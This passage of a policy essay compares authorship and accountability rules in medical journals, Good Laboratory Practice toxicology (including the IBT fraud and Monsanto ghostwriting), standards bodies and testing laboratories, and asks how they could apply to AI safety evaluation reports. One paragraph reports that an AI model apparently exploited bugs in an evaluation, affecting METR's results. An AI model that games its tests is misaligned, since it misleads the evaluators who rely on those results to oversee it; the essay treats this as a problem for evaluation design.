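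Some AI papers now have author lists on the same scale. Google's 2025 paper on its Gemini 2.5 models names more than 3,000 people. Such a list credits the people who built the model, but a reader who wants to know who tested whether it could help with biological weapons learns no more from the list than from the company's name. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the company as the author, but it was more useful in this respect because it sorted the staff under headings, one of which was evaluation and analysis.

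Medical journals allow a similar compromise. A group can put its collective name on the byline if the paper identifies the members who take responsibility as authors. The BMJ prints the group's name at the top and the individuals' names at the end, and each named author must fill in a conflict-of-interest form. METR or AISI could do this without changing how people cite their reports.

### When journals withhold a name

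BMJ accepts only people as authors, not organisations, but in exceptional cases it will print "anonymous" in place of a name. It may do so to protect private health information, someone's safety, or an author who is a whistleblower. The editor must still know who the author is.

COPE takes the same position. When a climate journal asked about publishing anonymous work by scientists under "gag orders" at the US Environmental Protection Agency, COPE supported the idea in principle, because minimising harm matters even more than transparency. It advised the editors to have a clear and defensible reason for each case, explain the anonymity to readers, and pass on any relevant questions. Under the preprint repository AfricArXiv's *Policy on Pseudonymous Submissions for Scholars at Risk*, moderators verify the author's legal identity, partly to check for conflicts of interest.

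Editors are less willing to grant anonymity when the only danger is embarrassment. The Embassy of Good Science's *Can a scientific paper be published anonymously?* describes two authors at a general practice who had found that patients suffered when the practice changed laboratories. They asked for anonymity to avoid seeming to blame anyone, and the editorial committee refused. The decision is harder when an author's career is at risk. In one such case that COPE discussed, the publisher agreed to anonymity but said it would want a risk assessment before doing so again.

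An AI evaluator who had received threats would probably qualify for anonymity under these rules, but one who merely hoped for a job at the company under test would not. The larger difference is that a journal author has to ask for anonymity and give a reason, whereas staff who publish under an organisation's name are anonymous by default and their employer need not explain why.

### Why an AI system cannot be an author

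AI models can now do much of the work in ICMJE's first two conditions, such as analysing data and drafting text, but journals still refuse to list them as authors because of the fourth condition. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that AI tools cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. If a model fabricates a result, it cannot be called before an inquiry or suffer damage to its career, so the humans who used it must answer for what it produced.

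Authors must also disclose their use of AI. In a section added in January 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, ICMJE asks them to name the tool and say what they used it for.

Authors should disclose AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, and AI help with data or analysis in the methods. BMJ wants authors to explain why and how they used the tool, and suggests that they summarise their inputs, the outputs and how they checked the outputs. In *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, the Royal Society reserves the right to ask for the prompts and outputs themselves.

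The table of contents of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists a review by Claude but names no human reviewer. Journal rules would allow Anthropic to print such a review, which may well catch real mistakes, but not to substitute it for one by a human who is responsible for the result. Someone chose the version of Claude, wrote its instructions and decided what to do about its criticisms, and under journal rules that person would be responsible for the review. The case for naming a human is stronger here because a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

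The same reasoning applies to models that run tests or grade answers. If an AI grader passes attempts that should have failed, responsibility for the error lies with the people who chose the grader and decided how many of its marks to check by hand.

### What carries over to AI evaluation reports

Contributor statements carry over most easily to AI safety evaluation reports. NISO says people can use the CRediT roles outside journal articles, and listing them takes a publisher perhaps an hour. Dated corrections carry over too, and Anthropic already publishes them for its system cards.

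The role of guarantor is harder to apply to AI safety evaluations. The BMJ requires a guarantor to have controlled the decision to publish, and nobody at METR fully controls that decision when the company being tested can block a report. METR could still name a person who is responsible for the analysis, and state next to the name what the company had the right to block.

A named reviewer's access to data also limits what she can answer for. ICMJE (2026) now recommends that when academics work with a company, at least one of them should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. METR's misalignment review would not have met an equivalent rule, because it relied on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

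Unlike journal papers, most AI evaluation reports have no outside editor, because they appear on the website of the company or institute that wrote them. A journal editor checks who the authors are, collects their declarations of interest, passes on readers' questions and can retract a paper against its authors' wishes. If the publisher of an evaluation report lets it stand despite a dispute, no editor can attach a retraction notice to it, and if the evaluators are anonymous, their identities may be unknown outside the organisation.

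## Who answers for a toxicity study sent to a regulator?

Chemical companies, like AI developers, pay for safety tests of their own products, and journals peer-review few of the results. A government regulator checks them instead, and it has more power than an editor because it can demand the raw data, inspect the laboratory and refuse to consider the laboratory's work. It also requires one identified person to sign for each study. American regulators began writing these rules in the 1970s, after they discovered that the country's largest toxicology laboratory had been inventing results.

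### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) performed about 22,000 toxicology studies in 25 years and, by one estimate, 35 to 40% of all such tests in the United States. Schneider's 1983 magazine investigation, *Faking It*, drew on grand jury testimony to describe an animal room that staff called the Swamp. A faulty watering system soaked the cages and flooded the floor, and 80% of the animals died during a two-year feeding study. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017) reports that the laboratory's raw data used an abbreviation that meant "too badly decomposed".

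IBT's clients could not have guessed any of this from its reports. Philip Smith, a technician, testified about two pesticide studies he wrote up in 1972. Paul Wright, who ran the rat toxicology section, gave him a table showing almost no early deaths among the mice. The colleague who tended the mice had told Smith that a great many had died, and that Wright had ordered 1,000 replacements and given instructions to keep them out of the records. So few control animals survived that IBT borrowed a control group from another client's study. Staff in that study had painted benzidine, a known carcinogen used for comparison, on the animals' skin instead of feeding it to them, so Smith had to convert the figures. When a Canadian regulator asked for the raw mortality data a year later, Smith spent more than half his time for four or five months inventing data that would pass inspection.

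Wright also had a conflict of interest. He worked for the chemical company Monsanto before and after his eighteen months at IBT, where he supervised tests of TCC, a Monsanto antibacterial. Prosecutors said that after returning to Monsanto he wrote important sections of IBT's report on TCC, and that he pressed an IBT scientist to change a finding of damage to rats' testicles. The report then went to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as IBT's work.

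The FDA uncovered the fraud in 1976. According to Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005), inspectors on a routine visit noticed that IBT's raw data did not match its reports. In October 1983 a Chicago court convicted three former IBT officials, including Wright, of mail fraud and making false statements to the government.

Estimates of the damage differ because people counted different things. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues report in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2008) that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told 235 companies to re-examine more than 4,000 IBT tests, and that the fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the US. Schneider counted nearly 2,000 studies that government auditors considered primary research, and wrote that American and Canadian scientists had declared the vast majority invalid. The Christian Science Monitor's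 *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) put the number of invalid tests at 801, though this may be the number the EPA had reviewed. Some of the invalid studies concerned Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, and Monsanto says it repeated all its studies.

Regulators responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). *35 Years of GLP in Germany* traces them to IBT and to similar findings at the drug company G.D. Searle. The FDA proposed its version in 1976 and put it into force in 1979. EPA (1983) announced matching rules for pesticides and toxic substances eleven days after the IBT verdict. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted international principles in 1981 so that members could accept one another's test data, which spares companies from repeating a study in each country.

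### One study from plan to archive

Suppose a company pays a laboratory to feed a new weedkiller to rats for two years. Under the OECD's current principles (OECD, 1998), the laboratory's management must first appoint a *study director* with suitable qualifications, training and experience. The study director approves a written plan of the study's aims and design, and the study officially begins on the day she signs it.

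If she later decides to change the design, she must sign a dated amendment. If the study departs from the plan by accident, she must record the departure and assess how much it has harmed the study. Wright's use of 1,000 replacement mice should have produced records like these. He could still have hidden the mice, but he would have had to falsify more documents and persuade more people to keep quiet.

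The technicians must record raw data promptly and accurately, and they answer for its quality. They must tell the study director about any departure from their instructions. A principal investigator can run any part of the work done elsewhere, but the study director, whom the OECD calls "the single point of study control", remains responsible for the whole study.

*Quality assurance* staff, who take no part in the study and report directly to management, check that everyone follows the rules. They inspect the work and compare the final report with the raw data. The report includes their own signed statement, which lists what they inspected, when they inspected it, and when they reported their findings to management and the study director. A regulator can see from the dates how regularly they inspected the work.

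When the study ends, the study director signs and dates the report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data. She must also state how far the study complied with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), so she can admit a lapse without abandoning the study. In the US, the EPA's regulations also make her responsible for interpreting the results, according to the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of federal rules. The laboratory then archives the plan, the report, the raw data and supporting material.

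Like the guarantor of a BMJ paper, the study director answers for the work, but she takes on that duty before dosing begins. A guarantor who agrees to answer for a paper when it is being drafted may find that nobody kept the records she needs.

Her signature would mean little if nobody ever checked the records behind it, and inspectors rarely do. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found that from 2009 to 2013 the EPA inspected 51 to 80 pesticide-testing laboratories a year, out of about 1,400. If every laboratory were equally likely to be inspected, each would go about 17 to 27 years between inspections. The FDA also inspects laboratories, but GAO recommended that the two agencies start sharing information about their inspections.

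A laboratory that breaks the rules badly can lose its business. The FDA may disqualify a laboratory only if it broke the rules, this damaged the validity of its studies, and lesser penalties have not worked or probably would not. The agency can then re-examine every application that relies on the laboratory's studies, including applications it has already approved. The company that paid for a rejected study may still have to submit the results, so the disqualification does not necessarily let it withhold unfavorable findings. eCFR's *Public disclosure of information regarding disqualification* lets the head of the FDA decide whether to tell other interested people about a disqualification.

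Disqualification punishes the laboratory rather than the study director. Naming her is more useful if the regulator has questions or prosecutors suspect fraud, because they know whom to ask first.

### Good records of a bad experiment

Researchers can document an experiment perfectly even if it could not have detected the hazard. Myers and colleagues raised this problem with studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that imitates the hormone oestrogen. The FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had declared it safe at current exposure levels, relying mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies. The agencies gave much less weight to hundreds of academic and government studies, many of which reported harm at low doses. Myers and colleagues objected that GLP sets no standard for study design or test sensitivity.

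One GLP study they had in mind used a strain of rat that responds to a synthetic oestrogen only at doses more than 100 times what women take in contraceptive pills. Finding that a little bisphenol A has no effect on such animals means very little. In two other studies, the researchers gave some animals a powerful synthetic oestrogen to check that the experiment could detect one, and it had no effect either. An American government panel refused to use those two studies. AI evaluators can make the same mistake if they give a model poor tools or too few attempts and then conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability.

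Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, replied that a regulator can obtain all of a GLP study's records, audit them and reanalyse the data, while journal peer reviewers usually see a summary of the methods and results. They added that industry mostly uses standard test methods that many laboratories have validated, and that novel academic findings may not hold up. They agreed that regulators should not judge a study by GLP alone, but thought GLP deserved extra weight.

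Myers and his co-authors answered in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009) that they had never opposed careful records. They also reported new problems with a mouse study that both agencies had treated as central. Its control animals had prostates more than 70% heavier than other laboratories had found. The published article gave the animals' age as about 14 weeks, but its lead author, Tyl, told an FDA hearing that they were six months old and a German hearing that they were five. She confirmed that the article was wrong. The error may have been made after the GLP stage, when the team turned the study into an article, so it does not prove that quality assurance failed. Officials could question Tyl about the animals because they knew she had led the work.

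Becker and his co-authors worked for trade associations, including the American Chemistry Council. Myers's group included scientists who had published the kind of low-dose research that regulators had discounted. Readers can take these interests into account because both letters list names and affiliations.

The two sides disagreed little about what GLP can do. Peer review would probably not have exposed IBT, whose reports looked respectable until inspectors asked for the underlying data. But good record-keeping cannot correct for using rats that are insensitive to the substance being tested, so someone outside the study director's laboratory needs to judge the design.

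### The glyphosate review that Monsanto helped to write

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a safety review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup. Its named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that the weedkiller posed no health risk to people at typical levels of exposure. Because they summarised other people's studies rather than running one, the review needed no study director or quality assurance statement, and readers had only the three names to go by.

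Lawsuits against Monsanto later made its internal emails public. In February 2015 an employee suggested a way to produce a new review cheaply. Company staff would write sections of it, and outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way, according to California Insider's *Journal Retracts Paper Often Cited in Saying Roundup Ingredient Glyphosate Is Safe*. A month later the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and members of its expert panel soon came under pressure.

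The email is strong evidence that Monsanto did more than the paper's readers knew. But it is one person's casual recollection of events fifteen years earlier, and it does not show who wrote which paragraph.

The journal retracted the review in November 2025. ScienceAlert names Martin van den Berg as the editor responsible. Nestle (2026), a blog post by the nutrition scientist Marion Nestle, lists several of his reasons: the authors may have taken undisclosed payments from Monsanto, and nobody could tell which parts its employees had written or how far they had shaped the conclusions. *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, published by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, also quotes his finding that the authors relied only on Monsanto's unpublished studies although other long-term studies were available. Van den Berg raised his concerns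 about authorship and conflicts of interest but got no reply. He stressed that he was taking no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

Borgert, Abdollahi and a large group of fellow scientists (2026) argue in a guest editorial, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, that the journal should reverse the retraction. A reader could believe both that the review's conclusion was right and that its byline was misleading.

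Named authorship probably did harm in this case. If the review had carried only Monsanto's name, readers would have known to treat it as the company's view. The names of three outside scientists made it look independent, and it stayed in the literature for 25 years. Naming them did not secure an explanation either. A list of contributions would have helped only if the authors had filled it in honestly. The case also shows why METR's notes on who drafted and edited its summaries are useful, since staff names alone would not tell readers who did the writing.

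### Which expert made which comment?

Regulators rely on scientists too, and the public may want to know who they are. Myers and colleagues complained that the FDA had released its draft decision on bisphenol A without saying who at the agency had prepared it. In Europe, campaigners took a similar complaint to court and won.

The dispute began with guidance that EFSA was writing for pesticide companies on how to choose published research. EU law requires a company that wants to sell a pesticide to submit relevant published research along with its own tests. EFSA asked outside experts on two of its bodies to comment on a draft. According to GMWatch's *EU institutions must reveal names of experts* (2015), a scientist working for EFSA had recommended a complete review of the literature, but unnamed experts replaced this with the Klimisch criterion, a way of scoring studies that favours those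 done under GLP. GMWatch campaigns against pesticides, and its account is one-sided. The names still mattered, because if the experts had ties to industry, their comments could help industry's studies count for more than those of its critics.

Two campaign groups, ClientEarth and PAN Europe, asked for the documents in 2010. EFSA at first refused to release the comments, then released them without the experts' names. It had already given the groups the names, biographies and declarations of interests of the experts who commented, but the groups could not find out which expert had made which comment. The groups lost in the EU's General Court in 2013 and appealed.

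In *ClientEarth and PAN Europe v EFSA* (2015), the campaigners argued that an opinion given as part of a public job was not private, and that the experts' names and opinions were already on EFSA's website. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments. It held that information linking a comment to an identifiable person is personal data, even if it concerns professional work and even if the name and comment are already public. The EU's data protection supervisor had joined the case to defend this broad definition.

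That did not settle whether EFSA could keep the link secret. Under the law, anyone asking for personal data first had to show that they needed it. If they did, the institution had to check for any reason to think that releasing the data would harm the legitimate interests of the people concerned. If it found none, it had to release the data. Otherwise, it had to weigh the competing interests.

The campaigners' general appeal to transparency failed at the first stage, because transparency does not automatically outrank data protection. Their second argument concerned critics' accusations that EFSA had chosen experts with ties to industry. The campaigners produced a study that had found links between industry lobbies and most of the experts in one EFSA working group, and the judges accepted that this made the information necessary. They rejected the lower court's objection that the campaigners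 had not challenged any particular expert's independence, since the campaigners could hardly do so before they knew who had said what.

At the second stage, EFSA argued that releasing the information could expose the experts to attack, and gave examples of attacks on individuals. The judges rejected this argument. EFSA had taken its examples from the campaigners' documents about experts' links to industry, and the examples did not show that naming the author of a comment would put anyone at risk. The judges reasoned that if a general fear of criticism were enough, any EU body could hide its experts' identities. They added that disclosure might help the experts by dispelling suspicion or letting them defend themselves. They annulled the decision and ordered EFSA to pay the campaigners' costs.

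The victory was partial. NutraIngredients' *EFSA hands over names attached to expert comments* (2015) reports that EFSA named the outside experts but not its own staff, saying that staff already had legal duties and were subject to checks. EFSA identified comments from national representatives only by country.

EFSA's founding regulation of 2002 also requires members of its scientific panels to declare their interests in writing every year, and EFSA publishes these declarations. At each meeting, panel members and outside experts in working groups must declare anything that might prejudice their independence on an agenda item. EFSA's 2017 independence policy bars experts from holding investments in companies that EFSA's work affects. People who have worked for such a company on matters a panel covers must generally wait two years before joining that panel.

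The judges did not think declarations of interest were enough. If readers know that one of twelve experts has consulted for a pesticide company, they learn much more when they also know which comments were his. METR's disclosure about its staff's social ties has the same gap, because readers can't tell whether those staff worked on a particular report.

The judgment applies only to EU institutions, so it gives nobody a right to see who wrote Anthropic's system cards. It could matter for the EU's AI Office, which is consulting outsiders on how to score evaluators. Someone who wanted to know which outsider made which comment would need specific grounds to suspect bias. An AI evaluator who had received a real threat would have a much stronger case for anonymity than EFSA's experts did.

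### Applying GLP to an AI evaluation

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview could illustrate how GLP might work for AI. Under GLP, a lead evaluator would sign a plan before the first of the ten attempts, fixing the budget at 100 million tokens and defining what counted as a completed step. If the team later raised the budget, she would sign an amendment. A colleague from outside the project would go through the logs, confirm that the model had completed all 32 steps three times, and sign a separate statement about what he had checked. AISI would keep the logs so that someone else could recheck them.

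| GLP role or safeguard | Nearest match in an AI evaluation | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, the company that commissions the study | The developer | An outside evaluator may work unpaid but still need the developer's permission for access |
| Study director | A lead evaluator who approves the plan and signs the report | The developer may redact the report or block it |
| Principal investigator at another site | The head of an outside team that runs one set of tests | The developer's report may credit only the team's organisation |
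| Quality assurance staff | Colleagues from outside the project who compare the report with the logs | A small evaluator may have nobody to spare |
| Archive | Logs, prompts, the harness and the exact model version | Usually only the developer can keep a copy of the model |
| Government inspection | A regulator that can demand the logs | No regulator routinely inspects AI evaluators |
| Disqualification | A regulator that refuses a discredited evaluator's reports | American developers need no accepted report to release a model |

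AI evaluators could easily copy the study director's role, but the director would have to answer for the interpretation of the results as well as the data. The colleague at AISI could confirm from the logs that the model got stuck in Cooling Tower, the simulation of industrial control systems, but not that this showed little about its skill at attacking industrial equipment. The EPA's version of the role, which includes interpretation, therefore suits AI evaluations better than the OECD's, in which the director signs for the validity of the data.

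Toxicologists also have more settled methods than AI evaluators. Becker and colleagues could defend GLP partly because many laboratories had tried out the standard tests that industry uses. AI evaluators often invent a new test for a new model, and the test may be out of date within a year. This would also be a problem for general accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Without agreed methods, a signed statement that the team followed its plan gives readers little evidence that the plan was good.

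An AI model is also harder to identify and preserve than a chemical. A toxicology laboratory must record a chemical's identity and batch, and it can keep a sample. An AI developer can change a model's instructions or safeguards after the test, and an outside evaluator who had access for ten days may be unable to return to the version they tested. Unlike the animals in a toxicity study, an AI model may also cheat. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model had exploited bugs in the test, so a GLP-style plan for AI would need to specify in advance how to detect cheating and how to count it.

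The largest gap is in enforcement. A pesticide company needs studies that the regulator will accept, so it has a strong reason to avoid a laboratory that might lose its standing. American AI companies can release a model without any outside evaluation. METR or AISI could adopt signed plans and quality assurance statements now, and Anthropic could do the same for its system cards, but readers would have to trust that the signatures were honest. At IBT, inspectors needed access to the raw data to discover that the reports were dishonest.

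## How do standards bodies and testing laboratories handle names?

Dozens or even hundreds of people may help write a technical standard, such as the Wi-Fi standard, so no one person can answer for it as a study director answers for an experiment. Standards bodies rely instead on votes, public argument and appeals, but they differ a good deal in whom they name.

### Four ways to credit a standard

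The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee and do not name authors in them. National standards bodies nominate experts to draft the text. JISC/JSA (2026), a briefing by Japan's standards organisations, quotes the rule that a final draft goes to all national bodies for a six-week vote. According to JSA, at least two-thirds of the voting countries active in the committee must approve it, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. The *ISO & IEC Codes of Conduct* tell participants to declare actual and potential conflicts of interest, but ISO and IEC do not print these declarations in the standards.

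IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards, names people much more freely. A typical standard begins with a list of the working group that wrote it and everyone who voted on it. IEEE warns that listed voters may have approved, disapproved or abstained, so being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The list is more useful for spotting interests, because IEEE requires participants to declare their affiliations, including anyone who pays for or sponsors their participation, directly or indirectly, so a consultant must declare the client who sent her as well as her own firm.

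The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, comes closer to scientific authorship. It usually allows no more than five names on the front page of a document, and those people must approve the final text. Instead of holding a formal vote, the chair of a working group decides whether there is rough consensus, meaning the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people are still unhappy. Much of the argument happens on mailing lists with public archives, so anyone can look up who objected and why. By contrast, METR's readers know that some of its team did not accept the central estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, but they don't know why.

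The IETF's main disclosure rule concerns patents. Participants must disclose any patent they know of that they, their employer or their sponsor holds and that may cover what they are proposing. The IETF publishes these disclosures. The rule is narrow, but it addresses an obvious temptation, since a company can make a lot of money by steering a protocol towards its own patent.

NIST, the American government's measurement and standards institute, names authors on some documents but not others. Its 2024 guide to attacks on machine learning lists four authors, two of them from Robust Intelligence, a company that sold AI security products, while its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists none. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline of a possible international standard, gives an office mailbox for comments and warns that all submissions will be made public.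 NIST plans to give the finished draft to the American committee that takes part in ISO and IEC's work, and expects to have no more say over the result than any other contributor.

One NIST document with named authors had a serious flaw. In 2006 NIST's Elaine Barker and John Kelsey published a guide to generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of its four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency. A year later two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on leaked documents, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST reopened the guide to public comment and dropped the method, and Kelsey publicly explained how NIST had come to accept it, as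 one would hope a named author would. But the byline had not helped expose the problem, because it did not include the method's designers. ISO and IEC had put the same method in a 2005 standard with no byline.

| Body | Whom to ask about an error | What participants must declare | What replaces personal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | The reader's own national standards body | Conflicts of interest, within the process | Votes by country, appeals by national bodies, periodic review |
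| IEEE | IEEE, which passes comments to the committee | Employers, other sponsors and known essential patents | A ballot that needs 75% approval, a balance of interests among voters, appeals |
| IETF | The authors, or anyone can file a public error report | Relevant patents | Rough consensus, public archives, appeals |
| NIST | The authors if it names them, otherwise an office | Financial interests, for staff in certain posts | Public comment and a federal procedure for requesting corrections |

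### The dispute over Europe's AI standards

The lack of names has caused a long argument in Europe. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, on matters such as risk management and accuracy, and leaves the details to *harmonised standards*. If the European Commission approves a standard, the law presumes that companies following it meet the requirements it covers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards through a committee called JTC 21.

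For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the committee's secretariat for a list of members and got no answer. Its researchers then searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

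The consultants were the hardest to classify, because they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumers' organisation BEUC, described an expert defending a comment by a colleague from the same company who was representing a different country. An anonymous participant described seven people from seven countries who all agreed and turned out to have the same line manager. That story may be exaggerated, but voting by country does have a real weakness, because a large company can join in several countries at once.

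People who advertise their committee work online may not be typical members, and the Commission said there were more than 200 members in all. The group had firmer evidence on the national committees that decide how each country votes, because a few countries publish their members. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. In Britain, which still takes part despite leaving the EU, two of 89 came from civil society.

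The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepted that industry had a majority, but argued that highly technical standards need industry's knowledge. It said that membership lists and minutes existed on a platform for participants, but that data protection and copyright prevented their publication. It added that anyone interested could ask to take part through their national standards body.

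In May 2025 the campaigners asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations under EU rules on access to documents. ClientEarth and PAN Europe had made a similar request to EFSA for its experts' names. In July, before the Commission had answered, the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Commission replied in August that it held no documents with that information.

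The European Commission gave a different picture of the membership in its reply to the Ombudsman in February 2026. It cited a survey by the committee's own group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be honest, since they covered different people at different times, and some of the independents may be consultants whom the campaigners counted with industry. Outsiders can't check, because the survey results are also on the participants' platform. Even the membership list there wouldn't explain the difference, because it shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

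The Commission attached a separate reply from CEN and CENELEC. Their rules keep working documents inside the process, but the public can comment on a finished draft before the national bodies vote on it. People who object to a sentence in the draft may therefore never learn who proposed it. CEN and CENELEC had also done more than usual to keep people informed about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), explains that people can comment on drafts without belonging to their national standards body. Some of the committee's leaders are easy to find. Davenport's slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, identify him as the convenor of one working group and give an email address for suggestions.

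The committee's secrecy rule is narrower than its critics suggested. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission's longer quotation shows that this applies only when people use information from outside the official minutes, and that the person concerned can consent to disclosure. Many meetings on sensitive subjects have a similar rule so that people can speak freely. But at least one participant read the confidentiality rules as a general ban, telling the campaigners they were too broad to allow discussion of even who was on the committee.

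The campaigners also wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude every company that sells AI, and much of the necessary expertise. That is a good argument against excluding people with conflicts, but a weak reason not to disclose the conflicts, since IEEE names its participants and requires them to declare their sponsors, and companies still take part. The Commission also said that publishing the committee's membership and documents would require assessing the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which includes selling standards. It argued that EU law obliged it to refuse access to preparatory documents because releasing them would harm the two organisations' commercial interests.

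It is harder to tell whether the missing names have made the standards worse. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large technology companies pressed the committee to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, and a Microsoft employee had edited both that standard and the committee's item on the subject. The Commission rejected 42001 for this purpose because it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. Officials could see this from the text without knowing who had written it, though knowing the editor's employer might have helped them decide where to look first.

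In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the EU's highest court had found an overriding public interest in disclosing approved standards but had not decided whether the same was true of minutes or lists of participants. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she decided the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration but encouraging the Commission to press standards bodies for more open procedures. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports a proposal by Yeung and Shaw to take contested subjects away from these bodies altogether. The Commission would preside over the rules on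 those subjects itself, through what the AI Act calls common specifications. In February the Commission had said it was not planning any at that stage.

### What a testing laboratory must put in a report

ISO and IEC leave names off their own standards, but one of those standards, ISO/IEC 17025, requires laboratories to identify someone. It was last revised in 2017 and covers testing and calibration laboratories, including those that test drinking water or crash helmets. It is mainly about whether a laboratory is competent to perform particular tests, whereas Good Laboratory Practice governs how individual safety studies are conducted.

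Suppose a water company asks a laboratory to measure the lead in a sample. The report must identify the laboratory, the customer, the sample and the method. It must give the dates of the work, the result with its units, and any departure from the method. It must also identify whoever authorised the report. The 2005 edition required that person's name, job title and signature, or an equivalent. The current edition requires only identification, so something other than a signature may be used. The report need not name the technician who ran the test, but the laboratory must keep a record of who did each piece of work and who checked the data.

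The standard has separate rules for interpretation. If the laboratory says that the water meets the legal limit, it must have a documented rule for accounting for measurement uncertainty. Only someone authorised to give opinions may offer one, such as that the lead probably came from old pipes, and the laboratory must label it as an opinion and record its basis. In AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, the count of completed steps would be a result, and the statement about weakly defended companies would be an opinion that only someone authorised to give it could offer.

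Laboratories must also continually look for threats to their impartiality, including those from staff relationships, and be able to show how they remove or reduce these threats. They do not have to publish what they find. The standard also does not require a laboratory to be independent of the product's maker, so an AI company's in-house evaluation team could apply for accreditation on the same terms as METR.

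*Accreditation* is a formal finding by an outside body that a laboratory is competent to do specified tests. The body's assessors examine records, watch staff at work and return periodically. They also expect the laboratory to compare its results with those of other laboratories, often by testing samples whose values the organiser already knows. Government AI institutes have run joint tests of models, and more such exercises would show how much a score depends on who measured it. A laboratory can use a method it invented if it first validates the method for the intended purpose. METR could probably show that its staff count successes and failures consistently. Validating the step from a time horizon to a conclusion about whether a model could automate AI research would be much harder.

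The laboratory normally sends its report to the customer, who decides whether to publish it. The customer and the accreditation body know who authorised the work, but the public may not. If AI evaluators copied the standard exactly, AI developers and accreditors would therefore know whom to question, but readers of a system card might not.

### Is an evaluation report a standard or a test report?

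NIST's outline separates tests from evaluations, much as OpenAI's playbook separates evaluations from assessments. A test measures a characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. An evaluation is a broader judgement, and testing is only one way to reach it. NIST thinks the methods are changing too fast for a detailed technical standard.

Consensus and balanced voting are good ways to settle what a rule should be, such as whether a standard plug has three pins. Tests and evaluations, though, produce findings, and agreement can't make a finding true. If countries voted that Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three attempts out of ten, the logs might still show that it did so in two, so a vote can't replace a person who has checked them.

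Readers can also check less in a test report than in a standard. The Commission could find the flaw in ISO/IEC 42001 by reading it, but a reader of AISI's report cannot tell from the text whether someone miscounted. This is a good reason to follow the laboratories in identifying who authorised the results and, if it was someone else, who authorised the conclusion about risk, and in keeping a record of who did the rest. It does not justify printing the name of everyone who ran a test.

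Some sentences in evaluation reports are negotiated, such as those in the METR summaries that Anthropic could edit. Readers would need to see METR's first draft, as they often could at the IETF, to know what Anthropic had changed. Documents that set rules for evaluators, such as AEF-1, are standards in the ordinary sense. For those, it matters more which organisations agreed to each clause, and who funds them, than who wrote it.

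## Does naming people improve their work or the public's trust in it?

Journals, chemical regulators and testing laboratories require somebody to put their name to a result, partly because they expect people to take more care when they are named. Researchers have tested that expectation on company auditors and on reviewers of scientific papers. Nobody appears to have run a trial on AI evaluators, so the evidence for naming them has to come from these other professions.

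### Naming the person who leads an audit

Companies listed on a stock exchange must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts, and a senior member of the firm, the *engagement partner*, leads the audit. Auditors are in a similar position to AI evaluators, because they need the cooperation of the company they examine, and investors rely on their conclusion without seeing most of the work behind it.

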